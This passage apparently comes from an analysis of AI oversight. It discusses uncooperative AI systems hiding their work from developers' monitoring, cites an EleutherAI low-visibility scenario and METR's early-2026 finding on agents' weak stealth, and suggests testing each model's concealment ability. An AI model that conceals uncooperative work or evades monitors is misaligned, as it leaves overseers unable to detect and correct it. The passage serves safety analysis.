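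The reply is weaker if monitoring is already poor. EleutherAI gives an example in which almost 40% of AI work is uncooperative today but developers can see only 7% of that uncooperative work. The visible rate would be close to the same 2.5%, and the uncooperative share could keep rising without an obvious warning. The group considers such low visibility implausible, but results from the audits that would test this have not yet leveled off.

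The delay also depends on the assumption that uncooperative systems have to develop their methods of evasion after they appear. But a new model could be better at concealment from the start because its general abilities had improved. METR's finding that agents were much weaker at stealth than at software work suggests that this had not yet happened by early 2026. Developers could check for this by testing each new model's ability to hide before giving it work on its successors.
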